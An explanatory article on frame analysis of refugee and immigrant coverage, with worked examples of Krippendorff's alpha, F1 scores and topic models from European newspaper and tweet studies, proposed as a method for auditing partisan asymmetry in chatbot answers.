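# Frame analysis of refugees and immigrants as a test for partisan asymmetry in language model answers

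## Frames, refugees and the question a partisan audit asks

Media researchers use frame analysis to describe how a text presents an issue, including which parts it emphasises, where it places blame and what response it recommends. They have long applied it to newspaper coverage of refugees and immigrants. It can also be applied to the answers of chatbots, which are programs built on language models (software trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it). This matters politically because parties often describe newcomers differently, and a chatbot that habitually describes them as one party does might favour that party without ever endorsing a policy.

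Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the government should raise the yearly limit on refugees. Here are three invented answers.

- "Yes. War drove these families from their homes through no fault of their own, and many now go hungry in camps. A higher limit would bring more of them to safety."
- "Yes. Some of the refugees who cross the border unchecked are dangerous, because greedy smugglers bring in anyone who pays. A higher limit would draw people into a programme that screens them first."
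- "Yes. Refugees have reopened shops in dying towns and they staff our hospitals, and the country is better for it. A higher limit would bring in more of them."

These answers all support the same policy, but they give readers very different ideas of what a refugee is. Someone who recorded only stance, meaning whether a text is for or against a policy, would count them as identical. The answer about hungry families uses a victim frame, which presents newcomers as people who suffer war, poverty, discrimination or bad treatment. The answer about smugglers uses a threat frame, which presents newcomers as a danger to safety, jobs, public money or national culture. The answer about shops and hospitals uses a welcome frame, which presents newcomers as people to receive or value.

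The same frame can also support opposite stances. An answer that argued against the higher limit because the journey kills people, and for more aid to camps near the war instead, would still present refugees as victims.

### What a frame does

The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the method its name in *Frame Analysis* (1974). Media researchers now usually quote a later definition from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which says that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make ..." in a way that promotes a certain reading. Salient here means noticeable, meaningful or easy to remember. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, in which certain civil wars were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, "atheistic aggression" was the moral charge against them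 and US support for the other side was the remedy.

The invented answers break down like this:

| Function | Victim frame | Threat frame | Welcome frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Families go hungry in camps | Dangerous people enter unchecked | Towns are dying |
| Cause | War | Smugglers who take anyone who pays | None given |
| Judgment | The families are blameless | The smugglers are greedy | Refugees make the country better |
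| Remedy | A higher limit | A higher limit | A higher limit |

The bottom row shows stance, and the answers agree there. The example can leave a cell empty because a frame need not perform all four functions, and many sentences in a text perform none.

What a frame leaves out matters too. Entman observed that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war now, or sanctions now with war likely later. The coverage hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so few people could form a view on it. Similarly, an answer about refugees may be accurate in every sentence and still leave out one side of the argument.

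The evidence that presentation can change minds is strong, at least in the laboratory. Entman describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain; the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The certain option was the choice of 72% of people. When the researchers described the same outcome as 400 certain deaths, only 22% chose it.

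The communication scholar Claes de Vreese points out in *News framing* (2005) that few political issues can be reduced to two wordings of an identical scenario. The three refugee answers, for example, select different facts rather than rewording the same one. Entman also warned that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on readers, who bring their own beliefs to it. A study of chatbot answers therefore measures what people get to read, and testing whether it persuades them requires a different experiment.

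Entman also criticized coders, the people who label texts, for often just tallying positive and negative statements and inferring the message from the totals. In the invented answers, this method would make the victim frame look negative because it is full of war and hunger, even though it is the most sympathetic frame.

### Frames for one issue and frames for any issue

De Vreese divides frames into two types. An issue-specific frame, such as the immigrant as a threat to jobs, applies to only one issue. An issue-generic frame, such as economics, morality or security, fits any policy issue. Issue-specific frames capture detail, but results are hard to compare across topics, and researchers who invent a new set for every study can too easily find what they were looking for. Issue-generic frames are easier to compare across topics and countries but capture less detail.

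For refugees, issue-generic frames can lose the detail that divides the parties. In *Modeling Framing in Immigration Discourse on Social Media*, Mendelsohn, Budak and Jurgens (2021) labelled tweets with both issue-generic and issue-specific frames, taking most of the issue-specific ones from a codebook by the sociologist Rodney Benson. In their example, a tweet about crimes that immigrants commit and a tweet about hate crimes against immigrants can use much the same words, and an issue-generic label such as "crime and punishment" could cover both. With issue-specific labels, the first presents immigrants as a threat to public order and the second presents them as victims of discrimination. A chatbot could replace one of these frames with the other in every answer while barely changing its issue-generic profile.

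So a partisan audit needs issue-specific frames. Issue-generic frames are also useful if the researcher wants to compare immigration with another issue, such as gun control.

### Refugee, asylum seeker, immigrant

These words overlap in everyday speech, but two of them have legal meanings. *The 1951 Refugee Convention*, a guide from the United Nations refugee agency (UNHCR), says the treaty defines a refugee as a person outside their own country who cannot or will not return because of a well-founded fear of persecution over race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. States may not send refugees back to a place where they face serious threats to life or freedom. The world had 41.6 million refugees at the end of 2025, according to UNHCR's *Refugee facts*.

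An asylum seeker is someone seeking that protection. In some countries, the term legally applies only to people who have applied and are waiting for a final decision. Not all asylum seekers will get refugee status, as UNHCR notes in its glossary.

*Migrant* is much vaguer. *Who we are*, a page from the International Organization for Migration (IOM), describes it as an umbrella term, not defined in international law, for anyone who moves away from their usual home, even within one country. *Immigrant* is narrower and refers to people entering a host country. The European Centre for Modern Languages (ECML) contrasts it with *emigrant*, the word for the same person leaving their country. From the receiving country's perspective, a refugee is therefore one kind of immigrant.

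Word choice can matter to an audit because different words may be associated with different frames. *European Refugee Crisis or European Migration Crisis* (2023), an analysis of Belgian newspaper articles, found that asylum seekers were more likely than refugees or migrants to appear in a negative frame. If a researcher asks one chatbot about refugees and another about asylum seekers, a difference in their answers may come from the change in wording.

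### When an out-group becomes contested

An out-group is a group that people see as outside their own community, and it becomes contested when the political parties disagree over how to treat it. Foreign groups are not always contested. The American refugee programme, for example, long had strong support in both parties (Santana and Kim, Associated Press, 2026, *Trump administration tells Congress it will admit 17,500 white South African refugees*). Admissions have since fallen from about 38,000 in fiscal 2025 to just over 10,000 in fiscal 2026 by mid-August (Dayak, 2026, *Refugee admissions to the U.S. are dropping sharply in Trump's second term*). All but five of the refugees admitted in fiscal 2026 came from South Africa (Walker, 2026, *Almost every refugee Trump admitted in 2026 came from one country*).

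Part of the disagreement is over who belongs to the nation. In August 2026 the polling company YouGov (2026) asked Americans what is very important for being "truly American". Speaking English was very important to 81% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats, and being born in the United States to 51% and 18%. But in both parties, more people wanted ethnic groups to blend into the larger society than wanted them to keep distinct customs. In the country as a whole, only 24% would deport everyone who came illegally, and 6% would let everyone stay.

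The partisan leaning of a frame can depend on which newcomers it describes, so an auditor cannot always assign the victim frame to the left and the threat frame to the right. In its notice to Congress, the Trump administration described white South Africans as people who suffer land seizures and other persecution, which is a victim frame, and as likely to assimilate in America, which comes close to a welcome frame. The South African government rejects the claim of persecution. A coder who assigned every victim frame to the Democrats would misclassify a chatbot answer that repeated the administration's case, so the coder needs to record which newcomers the answer is about.

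Public opinion also changes, so any comparison between a chatbot and "what voters think" needs a date. Kafura (2026), in *Fewer Americans See Immigration as Critical Threat; Two-Thirds Back Citizenship Path*, reported in November that Americans had become far less likely to see immigration as a critical threat.

### How an audit works

An audit in this sense is a test that relies only on the model's answers and requires no access to its inner workings.

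A partisan audit starts with a fixed set of prompts, the questions or instructions given to the chatbot. Every model gets the same wording, so that differences between models cannot come from differences in the question. The researcher then collects the answers, usually several per prompt, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

The next step is the codebook, a written list of frames and the rules for applying them. For example, it might require an explicit link between newcomers and some harm for a threat frame, and exclude a passing mention of border security. Researchers can draw the frames from the texts as they read or settle the list in advance. De Vreese reports that critics find the first approach hard to replicate, and cites four conditions that Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson set for a news frame. It must have recognisable features in the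 language, occur commonly in actual journalism, be reliably distinguishable from other frames, and be recognisable to other people. For an audit, the second condition would have to mean frames that occur in real political argument or chatbot answers.

Coders then apply the codebook to the answers. A coder may be a trained person, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) or another language model. Finally, researchers compare how often each frame appears in two sets of answers. The sets might come from two models, or from one model talking to a self-described conservative and a self-described liberal.

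The audit tests for partisan asymmetry, a difference in how a model's answers treat the two political sides or the frames each side prefers, though not all researchers define it the same way. A raw count of frames is weak evidence by itself. If victim frames outnumber threat frames four to one, the cause could be a political lean, or it could be that the question was about war refugees, a topic that naturally brings up victims.

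### Krippendorff's alpha: do the coders agree?

Frame counts have to be reliable before they can be compared. The usual check is to have at least two coders label the same texts independently, using the same codebook, and see whether their labels match.

The obvious measure is the percentage of texts on which they agree. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, call it "flawed in nearly all important respects". When a frame is rare, two careless coders who almost never mark it will agree on nearly everything. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that actually occurred with the disagreement to expect by chance:

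alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1. Agreement no better than chance gives 0. For two coders and a yes-or-no label, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, reduces the formula to

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d ÷ (n₀ × n₁)

where d is the number of texts on which the coders disagree, n₁ is how many times they said yes between them, n₀ is how many times they said no, and n is the total number of labels. With 100 texts and two coders, n is 200.

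For each of two frames, the coders might agree on 90 of the 100 texts, with each coder alone in saying yes on five of the other 10.

| | Common frame | Rare frame |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders mark the frame | 15 texts | 2 texts |
| Neither marks it | 75 texts | 88 texts |
| They disagree | 10 texts | 10 texts |
| Yes labels, no labels | 40, 160 | 14, 186 |
| Disagreement expected by chance | about 32 texts | about 13 texts |
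| Alpha | 0.69 | 0.24 |

For the common frame, the result is 1 − (199 × 10) ÷ (160 × 40), or 0.69. For the rare frame, it is 1 − (199 × 10) ÷ (186 × 14), or 0.24. Chance alone would have produced about 87% agreement on the rare frame, so the observed 90% is only slightly better than chance.

Krippendorff's rule of thumb, quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*, is an alpha of at least 0.8, with 0.667 as the lowest limit for tentative conclusions. Hayes and Krippendorff describe an alpha of 0.76 as modest. By those standards, the common frame barely passes and the rare one fails. This is awkward for partisan audits because if a chatbot seldom uses a threat frame, a few disagreements lower reliability most for that frame.

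### The F1 score: does the classifier find the frame?

Hand coding is slow, so researchers often train a classifier on some hand-labelled texts and test it on others. The F1 score summarizes how well the classifier does on one label.

Say there are 200 chatbot answers, and trained coders have found a threat frame in 20 of them. The classifier flags 25 answers, and 15 of those flags are right. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 15 ÷ 25, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of the true cases that it found, is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. F1 combines the two in a kind of average that drops sharply when either one is low:

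F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

Accuracy would overstate this classifier's performance. It labels 185 of the 200 answers correctly, or 92.5%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 90%, with an F1 of zero.

If the coders barely agreed with each other, a high F1 means that the classifier has learned to reproduce unreliable labels. F1 also doesn't show whether a classifier overcounts or undercounts a frame. The classifier above overcounts, flagging 25 threat frames where there are 20. Another could undercount, flagging 20 where there are 25, and still score 0.67 if it also got 15 right.

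## Refugee coverage in European newspapers, coded by hand and by software

Media researchers have coded European newspapers for victim and threat frames since at least the early 2000s, using two methods that measure slightly different things. Some researchers read each article and answer a fixed list of questions about it. Others use software that finds groups of words that tend to appear together, which lets them cover a hundred thousand articles instead of a few hundred.

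### Victims and intruders in Belgium

The communication scholar Baldwin Van Gorp examined eight Belgian newspapers from 2000 to 2003 in *Where is the Frame?* (2005). According to *European Refugee Crisis or European Migration Crisis*, he found that the newspapers portrayed asylum seekers, refugees and illegal immigrants as either victims or intruders. Coverage that used the intruder frame portrayed them as dangerous and as a threat to the country's culture and economy. Popular newspapers used the intruder frame more often than the victim frame, while elite newspapers were more balanced.

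Van Gorp's victim frame presents refugees as blameless but also as incapable of changing their own situation. A text full of victim frames may therefore express sympathy for refugees without much respect, and an auditor should not count it as welcoming.

Van Gorp also worked out how a coder can recognise a frame. *Loved and feared in fortress Europe* (Daalmans, Schaap and Rovers, 2020) explains his distinction between framing devices and reasoning devices. Framing devices are visible features of the text, such as word choices, metaphors, clichés and pictures. Reasoning devices closely match Entman's four functions, and a reader may infer them even if the text never states them.

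A grid that Van Gorp and colleagues published in 2018 lists both kinds of device for each frame. Van Leuven, Deprez and colleagues (2018), in *How do Flemish politicians talk about migration?*, applied it to politicians' own words in newspapers, on television and on social media. Besides the intruder and victim frames, it has a win-win frame, which is a kind of welcome frame, and a wealth gap frame, which blames migration on global inequality. This is roughly how three of the frames look to a coder:

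| | Intruder frame | Victim frame | Win-win frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants are | A threat to safety, public money and culture | Innocent people who need help | Workers who benefit the host country as well as themselves |
| Remedy | Restrict migration; make newcomers assimilate | Show solidarity; secure decent living conditions | Plan for the long-term benefits of migrant labour |
| Telltale wording | Migrants "imposing their laws" | "Vulnerable people" | Jobs that employers struggle to fill |

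Two coders searched each statement for such wording and recorded what they found, so that others could check why it got its label. In a test on 60 items, their kappa, which like alpha measures agreement corrected for chance, ranged from 0.617 to 1.

### From a frame to yes-or-no questions

Emmi Verleyen and Kathleen Beckers used a simpler scheme in *European Refugee Crisis or European Migration Crisis*. Their codebook, based on earlier work by Andrea Masini, has 15 descriptions of newcomers under three frames.

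| Frame | The article presents newcomers as |
|---|---|
| Negative | a general threat; an economic threat; a cultural, moral, ethnic or demographic threat; an administrative or logistic problem; an administrative or organisational burden; people with bad characteristics |
| Victim | victims of the global economy or business practices; victims of unjust government policies; people in dangerous situations; targets of racism or discrimination; people with poor living conditions |
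| Positive | a general opportunity; an economic opportunity; a cultural, moral, ethnic or demographic opportunity; people with good characteristics |

Each description works as a yes-or-no question. An article scores 1 on a frame if the answer to at least one of that frame's questions is yes, and it can score 1 on several frames.

An article might report that the reception centres are full, that families without a bed are sleeping outside in the cold, and that a local builder has hired three refugees for jobs he could not fill. It would score 1 on all three frames, even if the builder took up nine of its ten paragraphs. This could be a serious problem with chatbots, because an answer that covers several views would also score 1 on every frame, whichever view it dwelt on. Coding each sentence separately would preserve the difference in emphasis.

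The negative frame is also broader than a threat frame. One of the codebook's examples is a report that Belgium's collective reception centres, with 13,500 places, were 99% full. The quoted passage contains no accusation against asylum seekers. An auditor who wanted to measure threat frames would need to code administrative burden separately.

Verleyen and Beckers sampled 503 articles from 2015 to 2020, 233 from the elite newspaper *De Standaard* and 270 from the popular *Het Laatste Nieuws*. They each coded the same 48 articles to test their agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83 for the victim and positive frames but only 0.67 for the negative frame, at the usual lower limit for tentative conclusions. The breadth of the negative category is a likelier reason for the low score than rarity, because the negative frame was the most common of the three.

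The alpha of 0.83 for the positive frame is uncertain because the frame is rare and the test used only 48 articles. For example, alpha would be 0.83 if both coders found the frame in the same six articles and disagreed on two others, but 0.77 if they disagreed on three. A reliability test for a rare frame needs more articles, or a sample chosen to include more examples of the frame.

In the full set, 60% of the articles contained a negative frame, 40.9% a victim frame and 15.1% a positive frame. Only 6% had none.

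### What the choice of word and speaker predicts

The study mainly aimed to compare the words *refugee*, *migrant* and *asylum seeker*. The coders recorded which of these words each article used and estimated how each word changed the odds of finding a frame, controlling for the newspaper, the article's length, the period and whether newcomers got to speak.

The term *asylum seeker* multiplied the odds of a negative frame by 3.26. If half of the articles without the term had a negative frame, about 77% of comparable articles with it would have one. The term also halved the odds of a victim frame. *Migrant* or *immigrant* multiplied the odds of a negative frame by 1.87, while *refugee* had no significant effect on any frame. None of the terms significantly changed the odds of a positive frame.

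Newcomers spoke for themselves in 5.6% of the articles, or about 28. In those articles, the odds of a negative frame were 0.13 times as high as in the other articles, and the odds of a positive frame were 3.5 times as high. The direction of the difference is clear, but there are too few articles to estimate its size precisely.

Verleyen and Beckers note that they cannot tell whether the word or the frame comes first. A journalist may write *asylum seeker* because the story is about overcrowded centres. Word choice, speaker, newspaper and period together explain little of the variation between articles. For the negative frame, the Nagelkerke R², which roughly measures the share of variation explained, was 0.10.

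### Frames and counter-frames in the Netherlands

Daalmans and colleagues arranged their frames in opposing groups, so readers can see which frames counter each other, unlike in a list of separate frames. They studied 264 articles about refugees from April 2015 to March 2016 in the Dutch quality newspaper *De Volkskrant* and the popular *De Telegraaf*. They marked metaphors, slogans, arguments and images, grouped them by the reasoning behind them, and built the frames from those groups rather than starting with a codebook.

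| Level | Problem frames | Counter-frames |
|---|---|---|
| The refugee | Feared intruder; economic fortune-hunter | Innocent victim |
| The crisis | Epidemic | Manageable problem |
| Society | Societal and cultural threat; polarization; institutional distrust | Opportunities; solidarity |

In the fortune-hunter frame, refugees are really looking for a richer country and so count as "fake". In the innocent victim frame, they fled war, persecution or famine and count as "real". In the epidemic frame, a flood of people is washing over Europe and governments cannot stop it. In the opposing manageable problem frame, the numbers are not extraordinary and European leaders should have prepared.

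In a partisan audit, the question itself can favour one frame. Comparing opposing frames on the same subject partly solves this problem. For example, among answers that discuss the number of arrivals, an auditor could compare how many describe a flood with how many describe a manageable problem.

The pairing of frames with counter-frames is imperfect. The institutional distrust frame, in which indecisive politicians and aid organisers lose the public's trust, has no counter-frame. The feared intruder frame includes refugees who turn violent because of trauma, so a sentence about a traumatised man could fit both that frame and the innocent victim frame.

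The dominant frames changed with events. After two shipwrecks in April 2015, the innocent victim, epidemic and institutional distrust frames dominated the coverage. The terrorist attacks in Paris that November made the societal and cultural threat frame dominant. Victim and solidarity frames returned in December, similar to a Christmas effect Van Gorp had found in earlier research. The mass sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve then strengthened the threat frame. The other six news events that the researchers had picked in advance made no visible difference.

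Daalmans and colleagues report no totals and no score for agreement between coders, so their study is better evidence for the range of frames than for their frequency. The changes over time are a reason to collect all of an audit's chatbot answers within a short period, especially if the chatbots can search the news.

### How rare is the welcome frame?

Coders have to decide how positive a story must be to fit the welcome frame. Verleyen and Beckers' codebook lists examples of positive frames, including a project that matches refugees with hard-to-fill jobs in Antwerp, football clubs that invite asylum seekers to join, and a year of free music lessons for six refugees. Refugees contribute something in the job project but receive something in the music lessons, where another coder might see them as grateful victims. Both examples fit the welcome frame, but an audit would be more informative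 if it recorded the two kinds separately.

Coders find far fewer frames under a stricter rule. Verleyen and Beckers found a positive frame in 15.1% of newspaper articles. Van Leuven and colleagues, who accepted a frame only if the statement contained explicit wording for it, found the win-win frame in nine of 1,528 statements, or 0.6%. (The nine comes from their breakdown by party; their overall totals give three, apparently because the win-win and wealth gap frames were swapped.) The statements were also short quotations, which leave less room for a frame than whole articles do. Only 16% of them contained any of the study's four frames, whereas 94% of the newspaper articles contained at least one of three.

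We can safely conclude that welcome frames are rare in this Flemish material, but an auditor cannot use 15% or 0.6% as the normal rate for judging a chatbot. The chatbot's answers and the comparison texts need the same codebook and units of similar length.

The politicians' use of frames also differed strongly by party. Of the 245 framed statements, 179 used the intruder frame and 54 the victim frame. All 95 from the far-right Vlaams Belang used the intruder frame, as did 75 of the 88 from the nationalist N-VA. The liberals, Christian democrats, socialists and greens mostly used the victim frame. But the N-VA used the win-win frame six times and the liberals three times, while the socialists and greens never used it. In one example, the N-VA's Theo Francken, then state secretary for asylum and migration, stressed the importance of attracting highly educated migrants.

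These party figures rest heavily on a few people, however, and Francken alone made 61 of the N-VA's 88 framed statements.

### Ten thousand articles from Austria

*Shifting the refugee narrative?* (Greussing and Boomgaarden, 2017) used software to analyse 10,606 articles about refugees and asylum. Six Austrian tabloid and quality newspapers published them between January 2015 and January 2016.

The most prominent frames concerned the administrative work of coping with the arrivals, the security threat, and economics. Humanitarian frames and background on the refugees' situation appeared less often. As coverage grew sharply, it first used several prominent frames, then fewer. In the most intense phases of the crisis, tabloid and quality newspapers framed it very similarly.

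### How software groups words

Hajo Boomgaarden later took part in a study of five other countries that shows the mechanics of one such method. Heidenreich, Lind and colleagues (2019), in *Media Framing Dynamics of the ‘European Refugee Crisis’*, used latent Dirichlet allocation, a common type of topic model. A topic model is a statistical program that looks for words that often occur in the same articles. The researchers proceeded as follows:

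1. They collected 130,042 articles from 24 news outlets in Hungary, Germany, Sweden, the United Kingdom and Spain. All dated from 2015 or 2016 and contained a word for refugee or asylum.
2. They ran a separate model for each country. The program needs to know in advance how many word groups, or topics, to look for, so they tried different numbers up to 25 and settled on 10.
3. The program estimated which words belong to each topic and how much of each topic every article contains.
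4. The researchers read the top words of each topic, with help from native speakers, and gave it a name. They called a group with *border*, *fence*, *authorities*, *route* and *crossing* the border frame.
5. They assigned each article to the topic with the highest probability and ignored the rest.

The estimate in step 3 rests on a simple assumption. An article is a mixture of topics, and each topic gives every word a certain probability. The chance that a randomly chosen word in the article is, say, *fence* is then

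P(fence) = sum over all topics of (topic's share of the article × probability of *fence* in that topic)

Suppose an article is 70% border and 30% human interest. If *fence* has a probability of 2% in the border topic and zero in the other, it should make up 0.7 × 2%, or 1.4%, of the article's words. The program estimates both the shares and the word probabilities by adjusting them until the mixtures fit the words in the real articles as well as possible.

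Nothing in this calculation depends on the order of the words. "Refugees attacked locals" and "locals attacked refugees" look identical to the program.

The results differed by country. Hungarian coverage shifted from humanitarian aid to the border as people arrived. In Germany, the border frame was the most common until Angela Merkel said "Wir schaffen das" ("We can do this") at the end of August 2015. National refugee policy then became more prominent. Human interest was the most common frame in Sweden. British newspapers focused on refugee camps, especially the one at Calais, and Spanish newspapers wrote mostly about EU policy.

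Crime frames were not prominent anywhere, which seems at odds with the security threat frame that Greussing and Boomgaarden found in Austria. The countries may have differed, but step 5 can also hide a frame that is common without being dominant. For example, an article that is 40% national policy and 35% crime counts only as policy.

### Topics or frames?

Critics object that a group of related words identifies an article's topic rather than its frame, which is how the article presents that topic. Two of the frames in Heidenreich and colleagues' list, "elections" and "Brexit", look very much like topics. Their border frame covers whether borders should stay open or close, so articles for and against a fence can both belong to it.

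Treating word groups as frames can reasonably be defended, because selection is part of framing. When every article is about refugees, a newspaper that keeps writing about fences has selected a different aspect from one that keeps writing about families. Word groups can also pick up differences in sympathy. *Framing Displaced Persons In News Articles In 2015 And 2022*, a master's thesis (Bregoli, 2024), compared 12,676 Swiss newspaper articles from the two years. A solidarity frame was more prominent in 2022, when most of the refugees were Ukrainian, and a frame about political disagreement over refugees was missing that year.

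The defence works for selection but not for the role that refugees play in the story, and the victim and threat frames depend on that role. In *Frame Detection in German Political Discourses* (2021), Yu and Fliethmann ran topic models on nearly 24,000 articles about refugees from three German newspapers. One word group from the tabloid *Bild* included *rape*, *DNA* and *deportation practice*, but also *firefighter*, *accomplice*, *gasoline* and *Altena*. In 2015, a firefighter and an accomplice set fire to a house in the town of Altena where Syrian refugees lived, so the group probably mixed crimes attributed to refugees with a crime against them. The researchers described the group as crime and violence, which is accurate as a topic but could fit either a threat or a victim frame.

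Yu and Fliethmann also found that the groups overlapped heavily. Their coherence measure, which runs from 0 to 1, levelled off at about 80 to 90 topics per newspaper, at only 0.42 to 0.54. They suspect that the articles used vocabulary that was too similar. Words such as *Syria*, *country* and *number* can occur in a story about distributing refugees as easily as in one about security on a migration route.

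Heidenreich and colleagues checked whether their topics were distinct and whether each one picked out a consistent range of articles. They read three random articles per topic and country, 150 in total, or about one in 870. They also compared the topics' rise and fall with real events. The elections topic, for example, followed regional and national elections in four of the five countries.

These checks are good evidence that the software found meaningful topics, but they don't establish that it can identify victim or threat frames. For example, a rise in an election topic at election time shows only that newspapers were covering the election. To test whether the software detects those frames, trained coders would have to label them in the same articles without seeing its results. The researchers could then calculate an F1 score for each frame.

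### Do tabloid and quality newspapers really converge?

The objection matters for the Austrian finding that tabloid and quality newspapers became alike. During the busiest weeks of the crisis, all newspapers had to report the same border closures and bed shortages. Their vocabulary would converge even if one described the people at the border as families in danger and another as invaders. A measure based on vocabulary could then show similar framing where a human coder would see a contrast.

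Hand coding partly supports the finding. Daalmans and colleagues saw only subtle differences between their two Dutch newspapers, although *De Volkskrant* used the counter-frames somewhat more. In Flanders, Verleyen and Beckers found no significant difference between the popular and the elite newspaper for any frame, in contrast to Van Gorp's results from the early 2000s. But their sample was too small to rule out a difference. Given their standard error, the odds of a positive frame could have been anywhere from about 60% lower to 20% higher in the elite newspaper than in the popular one.

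A topic model could also easily miss a partisan difference in how two chatbots describe refugees, because the chatbots answer identical questions and their vocabulary will overlap even more than that of two newspapers.

### Keyword lists

Yu and Fliethmann tried a different way to avoid large-scale hand coding. They defined nine frame categories, including economy, security, morality and welfare, and asked five graduate students in political science to list words that signal each one. They added synonyms and words from an existing set of labelled news passages, and then removed words that were too general. A frame's score in a newspaper is simple to calculate:

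mention rate = occurrences of the frame's keywords ÷ all words in the newspaper's articles

Unlike with a topic model, researchers choose the categories themselves and anyone can inspect the word lists, which is a practical advantage. But the categories are mostly issue-generic and, like topics, can lose the direction of a frame. The economy list contains both *poverty refugee* and *labour shortage*, so a newspaper that wrote constantly about migrants fleeing poverty could get the same economy score as one that wrote constantly about employers needing workers.

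## Immigration frames in 2.66 million tweets

Topic models and keyword lists often fail to capture who does what to whom. A classifier trained on hand-labelled frames might capture this better. Mendelsohn and colleagues built one for tweets about immigration and used it to compare American liberals with conservatives.

The 2.66 million tweets were written in English in 2018 and 2019 and contained words such as *immigrant*, *migration*, *illegals* or *undocumented*. About 86% came from the United States, 10% from the United Kingdom and 3% from the European Union. The search list did not include *refugee* or *asylum seeker*, so the dataset includes a tweet about refugees only if it also used one of the listed words. The results therefore describe talk about immigrants in general and may not hold for refugees.

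### Heroes, victims and threats

Most of the issue-specific frames come from *Shaping Immigration News* (Benson, 2013), a comparison of French and American journalism since the early 1970s. Benson's ten frames present immigrants as heroes, victims or threats, and each hero frame is a kind of welcome frame. Mendelsohn and colleagues added an eleventh frame, for victims of war, from Jan Fredrik Hovden and Hilmar Mjelde's study of Scandinavian newspapers.

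The last column below comes from Benson's *Online Appendix Tables* (2013). It gives the share of American news stories from 2002 to 2006 that contained each frame, averaged over three newspapers and three television networks. A story could contain several frames.

| Frame | What the text says about immigrants | US news stories |
|---|---|---|
| Hero: cultural diversity | Their differences enrich society | 6% |
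| Hero: integration | They adapt and fit in | 13% |
| Hero: worker | They supply labour and add to prosperity | 24% |
| Victim: global economy | They suffer from global poverty and inequality | 9% |
| Victim: humanitarian | They suffer economic, social or political hardship | 64% |
| Victim: war | They come because of war or violent conflict | Not coded |
| Victim: discrimination | They face racism, xenophobia or religious discrimination | 17% |
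| Threat: jobs | They take jobs or lower wages | 8% |
| Threat: public order | They break the law or spread disease | 62% |
| Threat: fiscal | They abuse social programmes and drain resources | 11% |
| Threat: national cohesion | Their culture endangers unity and harmony | 9% |

Benson found that American news mostly portrayed immigrants as humanitarian victims or threats to public order, and that French news was similar. News in both countries rarely praised cultural diversity. Hovden found that Scandinavian stories about immigration differed from one another in two main ways, one of which was whether they portrayed immigrants as "heroes and contributors" or as threats, so the codebook's basic division is useful outside the countries Benson studied.

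### Labelling 4,500 tweets

Four trained coders labelled 4,500 tweets, a third each from the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. They marked every frame they saw, using the 11 issue-specific frames, 14 issue-generic ones and two that describe the style of the message. Each of the 3,600 tweets for training the classifier had one coder. Pairs of coders labelled the 900 test tweets and settled their disagreements.

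The coders had to read tweets literally. For example, they did not assign a threat frame to a tweet about wanting to "drive immigrants out", because it did not say that immigrants had done anything wrong.

Even so, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.45 on the tweets that two coders labelled, well below the usual minimum of 0.667. Tweets are short and often reply to something the coder cannot see. The task was also demanding. Even in an earlier project where coders chose just the main issue-generic frame of a news article, alpha was about 0.6. Settling disagreements probably made the test labels more reliable than the coders' original labels, but the training labels were not checked this way.

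Only 51% of the tweets had an issue-specific frame, while 84% had an issue-generic one. Most quotations in news stories about unauthorized immigration also lacked a frame, making no substantial argument about its problems, causes or solutions (Benson and Wood, 2015, *Who Says What or Nothing at All*). A chatbot audit should therefore report the share of answers without any frame. Otherwise, a model that avoids the subject could look the same as one that balances victim frames with threat frames.

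### What the classifier could do in 2021

The classifier used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The researchers trained it further on all the tweets they had collected, to adapt it to how people write on Twitter, and then on the labelled tweets. Its average F1 score was 0.71 for issue-generic frames and 0.55 for issue-specific ones. Issue-specific frames were rarer in the training data, and they are harder to recognise because the classifier must identify both the topic and what it means for immigrants.

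These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since far more capable language models can label frames without thousands of training examples. *Framing Migration* (2025) used a language model with human feedback to find frames in parliamentary statements and then label them. The low agreement between coders is a more lasting problem. On issue-specific frames, alpha was 0.49 both between two coders and between a coder and the classifier. When coders disagree this much, researchers cannot use their labels to show that a better model is an improvement.

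The averages also hide large differences between frames. F1 was 0.71 for threats to public order but only 0.10 for victims of war, the frame that may matter most in answers about refugees. The test set contained just five examples of this frame, probably in part because the search terms did not include *refugee*.

### Liberals and conservatives

Mendelsohn and colleagues then ran the classifier on the full collection. They estimated the ideology of American users from the politicians and other political figures those users followed, which gave them 1.68 million tweets to compare. For each frame, they calculated how the odds of it appearing in a tweet varied with how conservative the user was, controlling for date, tweet length, follower count and similar factors.

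The results come as logistic regression coefficients, which are easier to read as multipliers of the odds:

multiplier = e^coefficient

The coefficient for the humanitarian victim frame is −0.603, so each point towards the conservative end of the scale cuts the odds of the frame by almost half (e^−0.603 ≈ 0.55).

| Frame | Examples in test set | F1 | Odds multiplier per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim: humanitarian | 45 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
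| Hero: cultural diversity | 12 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Victim: discrimination | 60 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Victim: war | 5 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Hero: worker | 24 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Hero: integration | 14 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Victim: global economy | 8 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| Threat: jobs | 10 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| Threat: national cohesion | 11 | 0.38 | 1.61 |
| Threat: fiscal | 27 | 0.68 | 1.66 |
| Threat: public order | 52 | 0.71 | 1.66 |

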